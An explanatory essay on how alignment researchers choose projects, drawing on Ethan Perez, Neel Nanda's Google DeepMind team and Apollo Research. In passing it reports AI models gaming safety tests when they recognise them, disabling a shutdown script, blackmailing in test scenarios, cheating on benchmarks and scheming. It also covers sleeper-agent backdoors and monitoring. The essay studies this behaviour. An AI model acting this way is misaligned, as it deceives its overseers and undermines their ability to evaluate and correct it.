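# Choosing alignment projects by working backward from a theory of change

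## Working backward, working forward, and what Ethan Perez advises

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Much of their work consists of experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers can think of far more experiments than they can run, and even a careful experiment may turn out not to matter to anyone.

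One way to choose a project is to work backward from a desired change in how AI developers, other researchers or governments handle safety. The researcher asks what would have to happen just before that change, and keeps asking until the answer is an experiment that someone could run. The resulting chain of causes, from a piece of work to the outcome the researcher wants, is a theory of change. Some alignment researchers call it a "theory of impact".

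Ethan Perez, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, has described and used the method of working backward from a theory of change, and people often associate it with him. But in a 2024 interview he ended by recommending more of the opposite approach, which is to try something quick, see whether it works, and figure out the purpose along the way.

### Where the term comes from

The term "theory of change" comes from people who evaluate social programmes. Its first use is hard to trace, but *TOC Origins*, a short history on a website set up by the Aspen Institute's Roundtable on Community Change and the firm ActKnowledge, points to a group of evaluation theorists that included Huey Chen, Peter Rossi, Michael Quinn Patton and Carol Weiss. Weiss made the term popular in 1995. According to *Theory of Change as a Tool for Strategic Planning* (Anderson, 2004), she complained that the people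 behind ambitious neighbourhood programmes were usually unclear about how their programmes would produce change. They paid little attention to the early and middle steps, so evaluators had little to check along the way. Weiss wanted them to write down the small steps they expected and then track whether those steps happened.

The Roundtable added the idea of starting from the goal, which it called "backward mapping". Planners state the long-term outcome, ask which intermediate changes it requires, and then ask which early changes those require. At each stage they should list every necessary precondition, and together the preconditions should be sufficient. They also write down why they believe each link, why they think the list is complete, and why they expect their own activities to produce the outcomes, so that others can look for weak assumptions.

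The Roundtable tried this from 2001 with groups seeking grants from the Wallace Foundation for children's learning outside school. The trial ran into trouble because the foundation had asked applicants for detailed theories of change without first working out its own, and its vagueness about the goal made it hard for them to produce plans that fitted. Anderson also observes that the method takes a lot of work, especially when planners have little earlier research on which changes lead to which. Both problems are easy to imagine in alignment, where the final goal is "AI goes well" and nobody has seen the whole chain play out.

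### The same project from both ends

Effective Thesis' *Creating a Theory of Change*, a guide for people planning research projects, defines the two directions. Back-chaining, or working backward, means starting with an impact and asking what research could produce it. Forward-chaining, or working forward, means starting with a research project and asking what valuable goals it could serve. Perez calls them "top-down" and "bottom-up".

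Suppose a researcher worries that language models behave better when they recognise a test than they do in ordinary use. Working backward, the researcher might start from the outcome that AI companies stop approving a model for release on the strength of tests the model can spot. For that to happen, a company's safety staff would have to believe that their test scores are misleading. They would probably be persuaded by a demonstration, on a model much like their own, that behaviour gets worse once the signs of a test are gone. Before building that demonstration, it would help to know whether the model can tell a test from real use at all. The researcher could test that this week by showing the model a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asking it which is which.

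Working forward, the same researcher asks a model a few questions about whether it is being tested, notices that the answers are surprisingly good, and only then considers who could use the result.

Researchers can arrive at the same experiment by working backward or forward. Working backward may mean spending weeks without seeing any data, but the researcher then knows who the result is for. A researcher who works forward already has data but may not have an audience for it.

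Effective Thesis recommends working backward for well-defined problems, such as making a vaccine against a particular disease. Working backward makes it easier to notice the best way to reach an outcome, and it discourages wishful thinking about what a favourite research question could achieve. Working forward suits young fields in which researchers can't predict the concrete problems they will face, so general skill and a good network may be more useful than the answer to any one question. Alignment partly fits both descriptions, because it has specific failures to prevent and much uncertainty about what future systems will be like.

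Some researchers use the backward question to filter ideas they already have. The January 2023 post *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* lists the checks that Dane Sherburn, a former scholar in the AI safety training programme MATS, applies to candidate projects. The first is whether Sherburn can tell a believable story in which the project reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe. Another is whether any result Sherburn can imagine would change Sherburn's view of the research question.

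### Perez's tips, and a number that is easy to misread

Perez published two pieces of advice in 2024, only one of which deals with choosing projects. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (Perez, 2024), published in February, collects advice on how to do research once a project exists. Perez notes that he leaves out project selection, which he considers important but separate.

Perez opens the post with rough weights for what makes a strong collaborator. Getting ideas to work quickly counts for 70%, with 45% for implementation speed and 25% for a knack for making things work. Driving the project's direction counts for 20%, split evenly between day-to-day decisions and high-level direction. Clear communication and a miscellaneous category count for 5% each.

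Perez gives high-level direction, which includes judging which research questions matter, a weight of 10%. The weights describe people who work with him on highly experimental research with language models, so the 10% shouldn't be read as his estimate of how much the choice of project matters. He often sets the direction himself when a collaborator is new, and a supervisor who has already picked the project will naturally prize someone who can get it done quickly. He adds that he would shift the weights according to someone's role.

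Perez explains in the post why he likes to start with experiments. He usually tests a new idea by first sending 10 to 100 messages to various models in an ordinary chat interface. He then tries prompts with a few worked examples, then sampling many answers and keeping the best, then fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, is generally a last resort because it takes longer and needs more complicated code. He calls this de-risking, which means that before putting much time into an idea, he runs the quickest test that could show it will fail. He estimates that choosing the quickest test can yield ten or more times as much information per hour. If that is anywhere near right, researchers have less reason to debate at length whether to run a quick test.

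### Why he often starts with an experiment

Perez gives the fuller account in *How I select alignment research projects*, the transcript of an interview with Henry Sleight, who was then working with him, and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers. Perez says he sometimes picks a problem and looks for an approach. At other times he notices that a technique seems to be working, pushes on it, and thinks through what it is good for at the same time or afterwards. When Balesni asked at what point the theory of change comes in, Perez answered that for some projects it comes during the project.

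His first reason is that a trial often takes only a day, and sometimes a couple of hours or a few messages to a model, so a researcher loses little if the direction turns out to be unimportant.

The second is that results make a research direction easier to discuss. Perez once thought of a question that might reveal whether models know when they are in training or in a test, which is part of situational awareness. He had not ranked the topic first on any list, but he knew that people cared about it, tried the question on some models, and got interesting answers. He argues that it is hard to discuss in the abstract whether such tests are an important direction, because so much of the value lies in the details. After a day of experiments, he can write up what he did and why it might matter, share it, and use the reactions to decide whether to continue. He also thinks that many areas of alignment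 have lacked experiments, because people had talked about them for a long time without testing their ideas.

Around the time OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, few alignment researchers worked on language models, and almost anything they tried was new. Within a day or two, Perez found early signs that models could learn from feedback written in ordinary language, which led to a paper. He says that each clearly more capable generation of models brings back this chance to do new work easily, and he urges his collaborators to play with new abilities as they appear.

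Two of Perez's stories show how much a quick trial can change. In one, he was building tests of whether models would state a desire for power or express other worrying traits. Contract workers were writing the questions, and he grew impatient because each round took about a week. He told his collaborators on a Friday that he would get a language model to write the tests, and by the end of the weekend he had hundreds. The trial greatly improved his method but didn't change the project's aim.

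In the other story, Perez was an intern at DeepMind, looking for hard questions without known answers. He needed them for research on supervising models that know more than their supervisors. A colleague suggested having a language model generate them. The project changed direction that week and ended as a paper on using one language model to find inputs that make another misbehave. The experiment changed the goal itself, which would have been hard to plan for at the start.

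Some of his projects mix the two routes, and he told Sleight that he wasn't sure which one he follows more. One example is his work on adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to inputs that people craft to make a model misbehave. He gave a reason for choosing the topic, but he relied on experiments to choose between training the model to resist, having a separate monitor watch it, and reading its internal workings.

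### When he works backward

Picking whatever looks easy is a poor way to choose projects when some problems have deadlines. By 2024 AI companies had begun to adopt responsible scaling plans, which require them to solve certain safety problems before they build more capable models. Perez took this to mean that researchers had to deal with some problems in a particular order, and he gave it as a reason for his team's work on defences against jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training.

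Other projects depend on a question that no experiment can answer. Perez mentions AI control, which looks for safeguards that hold even if a model tries to defeat them, and model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a particular flaw so they can study it. Before building a model organism, researchers have to decide which flaw is worth demonstrating. Demonstrations for policymakers are similar, and for those Perez would ask people who know what policymakers find convincing.

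Perez's example is the sleeper agents project. His colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week just thinking about which model organisms the team should demonstrate, which Perez says is partly how they arrived at this one. The team took models with hidden goals or backdoors (behaviours that stay dormant until a particular cue appears in the input) and tested whether standard safety training methods would remove them. These methods included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. In some cases, neither method removed them.

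The week of thinking led to a result that is directly relevant to developers. They rely on those training methods, and the experiment showed that the methods can fail. But as with every model organism, the researchers put the flaw there on purpose, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary training would produce it.

Perez gives junior researchers two pieces of advice that seem to conflict. He says that a purely bottom-up approach will probably work less well for them, unless a mentor supplies a good direction or can check that theirs makes sense. But he closes by saying that the bottom-up approach is probably underrated in alignment, a message aimed largely at juniors. He has seen many of them spend a month reading, find a sharp criticism of every idea, and get discouraged, when they could have tried a fine-tuning run in an hour. The two statements are compatible if the newcomer has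 someone to ask, but the advice is much less clear for a newcomer working alone. Perez does tell listeners to consider whether it applies to them.

### How he screens ideas

Perez still seeks feedback on an idea that began with a hunch. He writes a two-page document with the problem, the motivation, a possible solution and the experiments he would run, and sends it to people whose views on AI safety he respects or who know how hard the experiments would be. At that stage, he says, the most relevant criticism is often that the project wouldn't be very important even if it were extremely successful. He singles out Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, as good at this kind of criticism. It involves some backward reasoning, since the reviewer assumes the experiment succeeds completely and considers what would follow.

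His warning signs are mostly about time:

- An experiment that takes more than a day is a problem, because the researcher can't start it in the evening and read the result in the morning.
- More than a week is definitely a warning sign.
- So is a month of preparation before the first result.

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez puts the practical limit for frequent experiments at about 16 hours. When a project breaks these limits, he looks for a simpler version that would give a similar signal. He allows exceptions such as RLHF, which a researcher applying the warning signs mechanically would have passed up. Getting it to work plausibly took many months of skilled labour, and it became a standard way to train language models.

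Researchers can also get stuck on a project that makes some progress but never quite works, because they can always say that another week would be useful. Perez finds it easier to stop when he can compare the project with a particular alternative and ask which excites him more. He suggests that junior researchers look for alternatives through conversation and two-page write-ups rather than by starting a second project. Each project takes time to get going, and a beginner who splits the week between two may get almost nothing done on either.

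MATS now runs a version of this in its Anthropic stream, where Perez is one of eleven mentors. According to MATS's *Anthropic* page, the stream starts with a session where mentors pitch projects, and fellows may pitch projects too. Fellows then have about a week to de-risk and try out the options before they submit their preferences. From the second week each fellow has a project, and whoever pitched it is the main mentor. The stream is looking for people who can run many experiments quickly. When a fellow takes up a mentor's pitch, someone experienced has already thought about why the project matters, which is the condition Perez attached to bottom-up work by juniors.

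### Are ideas scarce, or people to carry them out?

The sharpest criticism of Perez's method came from a commenter on the interview transcript, who summarized it as working forward from whatever seems quick and easy while paying attention to what other people talk about. The commenter argued that this should reliably produce papers that people discuss but that have "basically-zero counterfactual impact". Counterfactual impact is the difference a project makes compared with what would have happened without it. If a project is easy and its topic is already popular, somebody else would probably have done something similar, and the result is unlikely to change how anyone thinks about AI or builds it.

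This is an unfair summary of Perez because it leaves out the deadlines, the week of thinking behind sleeper agents and the two-page documents. The reader also inferred what such a method would produce without checking it against Perez's projects. But the criticism is partly right. Perez says in the interview that he doesn't have especially strong intuitions about alignment and often takes it as a good sign that people are talking about a topic. A researcher who chooses projects that way will tend to work on topics that others are also moving toward.

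In his reply, Perez conceded that people who don't like his research should ignore his advice on choosing projects, and that the forward approach is controversial on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of alignment, though less so among machine learning researchers. He called back-chaining "pretty standard in the alignment community", said he was excited about it too, and named sleeper agents and model organisms as work he had done that way.

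He defended working forward on the grounds that some promising research agendas already exist and hardly anyone is carrying them out. A team that works fast and well might double the amount of good work on one of them, which would be counterfactual impact without requiring a new idea. He accepted that anyone who thinks the existing agendas are unpromising, or already get more attention than they deserve, should not choose projects his way. He guessed that he and his critic really disagreed about whether alignment is short of ideas or short of execution.

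Perez reports that when he compares notes with another group that seems to be doing the same thing, he almost always finds that its problem is somewhat different. In his tips for junior researchers, he also says that others almost never beat them to a result. If so, the claim that someone else would have done the work looked weak in 2024. But these are one researcher's impressions, and Perez himself expected more overlap if the field grew. A single MATS stream now has eleven Anthropic mentors, all looking for people who run experiments quickly, so it is harder to assume that a popular agenda lacks researchers.

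The critic also charges that such projects won't change how people think or build. Working faster doesn't address this, because a team could double an agenda's output without any reader doing anything differently. To find out whether a project would change anything, a researcher has to ask who would act on the result. That means reasoning back from the outcome, whether before the first experiment or soon after it.

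## From a safety goal to an experiment: Neel Nanda's method

Neel Nanda leads a Google DeepMind team that works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Researchers can record every number in a network and still not know why it behaves as it does. Outsiders often ask what the work is for, and Nanda first answered with a list of reasons. His team later published a procedure for working backward from a safety goal to an experiment, with more detailed steps than Perez gives.

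### Nineteen reasons and a rebuttal

Nanda (2022), in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, collected 19 arguments he had heard for how interpretability could reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. One is that interpretability would speed up the rest of alignment research, because researchers could look inside a model to find out why it gave a bad answer. Another is auditing, in which a company checks a trained model for misalignment and releases it only if it is confident that the model is safe. A more modest version, auditing for deception, requires only enough understanding to catch a model that is deceiving its developers. Nanda thought that looking at scattered parts of the network might plausibly be enough for this. He also included the view that understanding these systems is so obviously useful that nobody needs a theory of impact for it.

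Nanda asked a small discussion group to rate the arguments, and it rated the speed-up highest and auditing for deception second. He warned readers not to take the ratings seriously.

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) went through the list and rejected most of it. He argued that, in general, whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. He wrote that if DeepMind announced it had discovered deception in a language model, it would most likely have found the deception by ordinary prompting.

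A month later he debated Lucius, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, in *Charbel Raphael and Lucius Discuss Interpretability*. The host suggested that he begin with his strongest argument, and he claimed that auditing for deception is out of reach. His post gives several reasons. Researchers had worked out how GPT-2, a small early language model, chooses between two names when it completes a sentence, but he couldn't see how mapping such circuits would help anybody detect deception. He also cited Evan Hubinger's eight-level scale of interpretability, on which only the top two levels offer some means against deception, and put the field at level two.

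He also quoted Hubinger's argument that there may be no plan for deception to find. A model might behave well around its overseers simply because it reasons that this is a good way to gain influence. It needn't have planned to deceive them later, just as a factory cleaning robot needn't have a plan for finding itself in a jungle. Even a complete inventory of the concepts inside a model wouldn't settle whether it would later deceive its overseers, because a component that responds to pictures of guns may only mean that the model can recognise guns.

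Parts of this are out of date. Researchers have since extracted a hidden goal from a model that their colleagues had trained to have one, and Charbel-Raphaël became more optimistic about the field. But his doubts about certifying a model as safe have held up well. In a companion post to the team's method, Google DeepMind describes interpretability as good at qualitative insight but weak on completeness and precision. The team therefore picks goals that don't require high-confidence explanations. It would rather collect evidence about why a model did one suspicious thing than try to prove the model is aligned.

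Even if every argument on the list is sound, a researcher still has to choose a project. Someone who wants to audit models for deception could map a circuit in GPT-2, build a lie detector or read a model's written reasoning. The goal alone gives no reason to prefer any of these, and after six months the researcher may be unable to tell whether the work has made progress. In a later review of his post, Nanda said he preferred to keep several theories in mind rather than work backward from a "specific and fragile" one. That protects a researcher against a single bad assumption, but someone with 19 theories in mind can justify almost any project.

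### Theory of change, North Star, proxy task

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind described its procedure in the December 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In it, the team announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would work on specific safety problems instead.

For what the team calls a focused project, the researcher starts with a theory of change for how the work could help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. The researcher then finds a problem that somebody must solve for that theory to come true. This problem becomes the project's North Star, an intermediate goal that would leave the world better prepared if reached. A North Star usually concerns future models, which nobody can study yet, so the researcher turns it into a proxy task, an objective task on today's models, and spends the project trying to solve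 that.

The same theory of change can lead to different experiments. Suppose the aim is to catch an AI that is scheming against its developers. One possible North Star is to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems. Researchers can work toward it by training a model organism with a known goal and seeing whether colleagues who don't know the goal can extract it. Another North Star is to detect deception, and a possible proxy task is to spot a model lying in a natural setting, for example about whether it faked its software tests. The team has doubts about this task because researchers would first have to find natural examples and establish that the model was really deceiving someone. The team thinks it would be reasonable to postpone work on lie detection until better examples are available.

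Google DeepMind judges a proxy task by asking whether success on it would make you believe you had made progress toward the North Star. If not, you need another task. Perez's reviewers also imagine that a project succeeds and ask what follows, but DeepMind's question is narrower and easier to answer. A researcher can ask it about a single measurement before running anything, and will often find that improving the measurement would be satisfying but wouldn't change anyone's mind.

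One project the team supervised followed this order from the start, at least in the team's simplified history. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted better control over fine-tuning. Training data sometimes contains a misleading cue that developers can't remove, such as hints that the model is in a training environment. Their North Star was to control what a model learns even when the data contains such a cue. For the proxy task, they took data in which every example contained a misleading cue and tried to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. After several failed methods and a change of datasets, they found that they could block unwanted concepts in the model's internal activity during training. The theory of change and the basic task stayed the same throughout.

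### Simplest method first

Once researchers have a proxy task, they should try the methods that take the least effort before anything elaborate. The team lists prompting, reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), probing and steering. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a property from the model's internal activity. Steering changes the model's behaviour by adding something to that activity or subtracting something from it. The team supports work on new methods once the standard ones have failed on a task that matters. Perez similarly starts with quick tests and works up from there.

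In the team's example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had been warned that the machine would shut down before it finished them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The researchers wanted to know whether this was real misalignment or had a harmless explanation. They read the chain of thought and found that the model was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and let the machine shut down. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation.

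Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not apply to every model. The original result also supports Charbel-Raphaël's general complaint, since a team of interpretability specialists answered its question without looking inside the model.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

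Looking inside the model did help in the case Google DeepMind uses to introduce its method. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it ran the model through its existing alignment tests and measured a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour. The model still wasn't perfectly aligned, but it had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one, it chose the most ethical action in order to pass.

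DeepMind lays out the backward reasoning as follows:

- **Theory of change:** developers need to be able to evaluate how aligned future models are.
- **North Star:** stop models from acting differently when someone tests them.
- **Proxy task:** find a behaviour in a current model that depends on evaluation awareness, and try to suppress the awareness.

The obvious alternative to steering is to write more realistic tests. The team expects this to help for a while, then fail as models learn to recognise the tests. Models can already recognise text written by another language model, which rules out most easy ways of producing tests. Steering has different weaknesses, so it can be useful where realistic tests fail.

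Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a steering vector. Researchers make one by giving the model two prompts that differ in the concept they care about and recording its internal activity on each. The difference between the two recordings is a direction that roughly represents the concept. Lindsey's team made a vector for evaluation awareness from a single pair of prompts and subtracted it from the model's internal activity during the tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

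This is good evidence that the 0% score was misleading, but weaker evidence about the true rate. The intervention only partly removed the awareness, and DeepMind's researchers consider today's alignment tests highly contrived, so 8% in these scenarios doesn't mean the model misbehaves in 8% of real conversations.

The vector may also have caused the misbehaviour. A direction that represents "this is a test" could also contain other concepts, some related to misalignment, and subtracting it might push a model toward bad actions it would never otherwise take. DeepMind doesn't think this happened with Sonnet 4.5 but says researchers must check for it. They could, for instance, steer with unrelated vectors of the same strength and see whether misbehaviour rises just as much.

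The steps from theory to experiment were partly reconstructed afterward. According to the DeepMind post, Lindsey said the project began with curiosity about what would happen if the team steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. The model then blackmailed more in the test scenarios. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful during the research. The case shows that the method can explain why a project was worth doing, but not that somebody following the method would have thought of the project.

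Lindsey also reports that several steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test, yet didn't lead to blackmail. A researcher who tried many vectors and kept the one that produced the most blackmail would be selecting for misbehaviour, so the blackmail rate would no longer be a valid measurement. DeepMind therefore says that researchers should optimise only for suppressing awareness, not for the misalignment rate.

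### Evaluation awareness in late 2026

The problem has grown since then. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests new models before their release, reported in a post on 2 December 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that some of these properties had weakened faster than they had anticipated. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months.

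A model can suspect a test without behaving any differently, so developers can't judge how far to distrust their scores just from how common evaluation awareness is. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 on these grounds. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 were the most situationally aware of its recent models. It also found signs inside Mythos 5.2 that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But according to cheema, the company gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The comparison between 0% and 8% for Sonnet 4.5 was an attempt at such an estimate.

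Two results from November 2026 suggest that the original proxy task now needs adjusting. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations with how they behaved when making similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, the opposite of what happened with Sonnet 4.5. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its scores, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the scores in opposite directions.

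A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, fits that finding. Adding one line to the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the earlier Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line revealed both that the model was in a test and roughly what the test was about, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

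If a model's guess about the purpose of a test matters more than its suspicion that it is being tested, removing the suspicion may not be enough. Developers still want models to act the same way in tests and in use, so the North Star is unchanged. But researchers may now need a proxy task that also covers what the model thinks the test is for.

### A year of measuring the wrong thing

Google DeepMind came to insist on proxy tasks partly because of its own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which took up much of 2024. At any point inside a language model, its activity is a long list of numbers, *x*, that people can't read directly. An SAE approximates the list as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

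*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each direction *d* is a feature, which researchers hope will correspond to something a person can name. Each weight *f* measures how strongly that feature is present. Training pushes most of the weights to zero, so only a few features describe the model's activity at any moment.

The team judged its SAEs by the trade-off between sparsity (how few features are active at once) and approximation error (how much is lost when the SAE's version replaces the original activity). It found designs with lower error at the same sparsity, but it had no way to interpret the improvement. Zero error would have been wonderful but was highly unrealistic, and nobody knew how low the error had to be before SAEs became useful for anything. The team had hoped to learn whether SAEs could make a model's activity readable in general, and after the first six months it felt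 it hadn't learned much either way.

The team learned more from proxy tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this mostly proved wrong. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model). They did well at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signs of whether a model knows facts about a person or place. The team concluded that SAEs are a powerful tool for discovery, but that researchers who already know what they are looking for should build a dataset for it instead. It cut back its SAE research as a result.

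The Sonnet 4.5 project gave similar evidence. DeepMind's researchers say they would have predicted in 2024 that SAEs would make it easier to steer against an abstract concept like evaluation awareness, but SAEs did no better than the vector from one pair of prompts. The DeepMind team had become less hopeful about SAEs, while the critic Charbel-Raphaël had become more hopeful about interpretability mainly because of them. The evidence on SAEs was therefore not clear-cut, and the team doubts it could have reached its conclusion confidently without proxy tasks.

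### When the proxy replaces the goal

Researchers could reduce approximation error without getting closer to what they wanted, and a proxy task can go wrong in the same way. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. DeepMind's example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss any model that deceives strategically. The hidden-goal exercise had a milder version of this flaw. The researchers looking for the goal had a dataset in which a small fraction of documents were obviously suspicious, so some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. The DeepMind team still admires that work, but isn't sure the solutions would succeed on a real hidden goal.

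*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that metrics crowd out understanding. Interpretability takes a lot of resources, and under the DeepMind approach it competes with less demanding methods that never look inside the model. Only work that beats those methods survives, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. Researchers may intend to pursue both understanding and performance, but in practice "the metric one eats the other". The post advises researchers to commit to one.

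Google DeepMind partly answers this critique by arguing that a proxy task can itself test understanding. If researchers believe that a single direction inside a model controls its refusals, they can predict that removing the direction will make the model comply with harmful requests, and then try it. Such a project only has to make a nontrivial prediction and get it right, and beating a simpler method matters less. But the team also thinks that interpretability contributes to safety mostly through methods, and that comparing these methods with simpler ones is crucial. The pressure that the critique describes therefore applies to most of the work the team wants to see. The team openly accepts this because it cares more about whether AGI goes well than about whether its work still counts as interpretability.

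The method's main safeguard is that researchers keep looking for flaws in their proxy tasks. They should regularly ask how success on a task could differ from what they care about and what they would miss by tracking only the score, and they should test their technique on different data. They should also check the task against the North Star and change it if it no longer serves that goal. They can add restrictions that make the task more like the future problem. For example, to imitate studying an AI too clever for people to follow, researchers could avoid reading the model's outputs themselves and show them only to a weaker model.

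When no good proxy task exists yet, the team usually advises waiting. For example, the team considers it extremely important to detect deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words, because nobody could simply read their chain of thought. But it is so unsure what such models will look like that it finds the problem hard to study productively now.

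## Who would act on the result, and how to test each link

Researchers can use a proxy task to show that a method works, but the method makes nobody safer until someone uses it. The Anthropic researchers who suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked for the company that made the model, so the people who needed their result were colleagues. Most researchers are further from the people who could use their results, so they have to work out who would act on a result and what that person would need to see first.

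### The people who could use it

A developer's training team can change how the company makes its models. Before adopting a new method, the team will probably want evidence that it works on a model about as capable as their own and doesn't make the model worse at other things.

A deployment team, which chooses the safeguards around a finished model, has more practical concerns. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions that a filter against dangerous requests has to meet. The filter must add little computation or delay, let users see the answer as the model writes it, and rarely block legitimate requests. The team must also be able to update it as new threats appear.

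Outside auditors need access to the model, information about it and enough time. They often get little of any of these, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The EU's code of practice asks companies for "appropriate" access but doesn't define "appropriate". If a researcher invents a test that reads a model's internal activity, an auditor who is only allowed to send the model messages can't use it.

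Other researchers are the easiest users to reach, since they need only a clear write-up and preferably the code and data. But they usually pass the result along, so somebody else still has to change a model or a rule. Regulators can change the rules, but they need legal authority and evidence they can rely on without seeing a company's secrets. Apollo Research proposes that an independent assessor review the sensitive material and report only the conclusion.

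The "lean startup" approach to early-career research, which an AI governance researcher wrote up for newcomers, includes a quick way to check whether a project has a user. In this approach, newcomers think of themselves as entrepreneurs whose customers are the wider research community. Before starting a project, they imagine that it produces a strong, unexpected conclusion, then ask whether that conclusion would matter to anyone and whether it should change what regulators require or what AI companies do. Perez's reviewers asked a similar question about his two-page proposals.

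As cheema's criticism of Anthropic implies, a deployment team couldn't do much with a count of how often a model recognises safety tests. But the team could delay a release if a researcher showed that the model behaves much worse when it doesn't recognise the tests.

A project that fails this best-case test probably needs a new question. Passing is weaker evidence that the project will have an effect, because people don't always act on a result even when it gives them good reason to. One commenter on the lean startup advice objected that it seems to optimise for the attention of senior researchers, who may be interested in a result that no company would use.

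### Apollo Research's four routes

Apollo Research published a theory of change when it launched in May 2023 and has since reported on much of what happened. It had four routes to impact:

- **Research:** academics and AI companies could use and extend its work, even if Apollo never got access to the most advanced models.
- **Auditing:** Apollo could help companies find out whether a model was strategically deceptive before they released it.
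- **Demonstrations:** showing dangerous abilities in a controlled setting could shift the burden of proof, so that companies would have to explain why their models are safe, as in medicine or aviation.
- **Governance:** its staff could give technical advice on guidelines and laws.

Apollo said this would not solve alignment, but hoped that good tests would give developers more than one attempt. A company that catches a misaligned model before release can change its training and try again. Without such tests, the problem might not be discovered until it causes an accident.

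Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) extends the auditing route to five kinds of audit. Auditors could examine a model's behaviour and internals, the design of its training, the plan for deploying it, the security around it, and the institutions that control it. Two of the post's eight assumptions are that regulators will require independent audits and that they will require action when an audit finds something alarming. Apollo wrote that auditing would have little point if nobody acted on the recommendations.

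Three more assumptions concern the conditions auditors work in: audits are affordable, only a few organisations can build the most powerful models, and a model can't escape during training, before anyone has audited it. The rest are technical: researchers can make progress on alignment by studying current systems, interpretability will improve, and developers won't train their models to pass the audits. Apollo also worried that auditors with only a few large customers would be lenient with them.

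### What happened to the routes

For the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Apollo Research demonstrated that a language model under pressure could deceive the user it was working for. Apollo Research (2024) reports that key decision-makers saw the demonstration, and that the head of the US financial regulator mentioned it in a speech. This shows that the right people heard about the result, but not that it changed any of their decisions.

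Auditing grew into regular work. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 15 rounds of assessment for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between August 2024 and July 2026. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of another model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 in invented situations where scheming would help the model reach a goal. According to *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, the model schemed so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. The version Anthropic released in May 2025 schemed about half as often when the prompt didn't push it hard toward a goal, but there was no significant change when the prompt did.

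This resembles the second attempt that Apollo had hoped audits would allow. But Anthropic might have kept training the model anyway, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the advice caused the improvement. Apollo still isn't sure whether its advice was right or too cautious. It didn't know how Anthropic had trained the model or what safeguards would be in place, and it struggles to turn results from toy situations into recommendations. It now thinks it should have told Anthropic to investigate where the scheming came from and do more safety training before deployment, which a developer could act on more easily.

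Apollo Research abandoned one line of argument because of its own test results. In *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024), it worked with several other groups on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A developer might argue that its model lacks the reasoning ability to scheme, that it couldn't do serious harm by scheming, or that safeguards would hold even if it tried. According to Apollo's *18-month update* (2024), the team had worked mainly on tests for the inability to scheme. Then several leading models schemed in those tests, so developers could no longer rely on a general claim of inability. Apollo planned to work next on the argument about harm, then on the one about safeguards.

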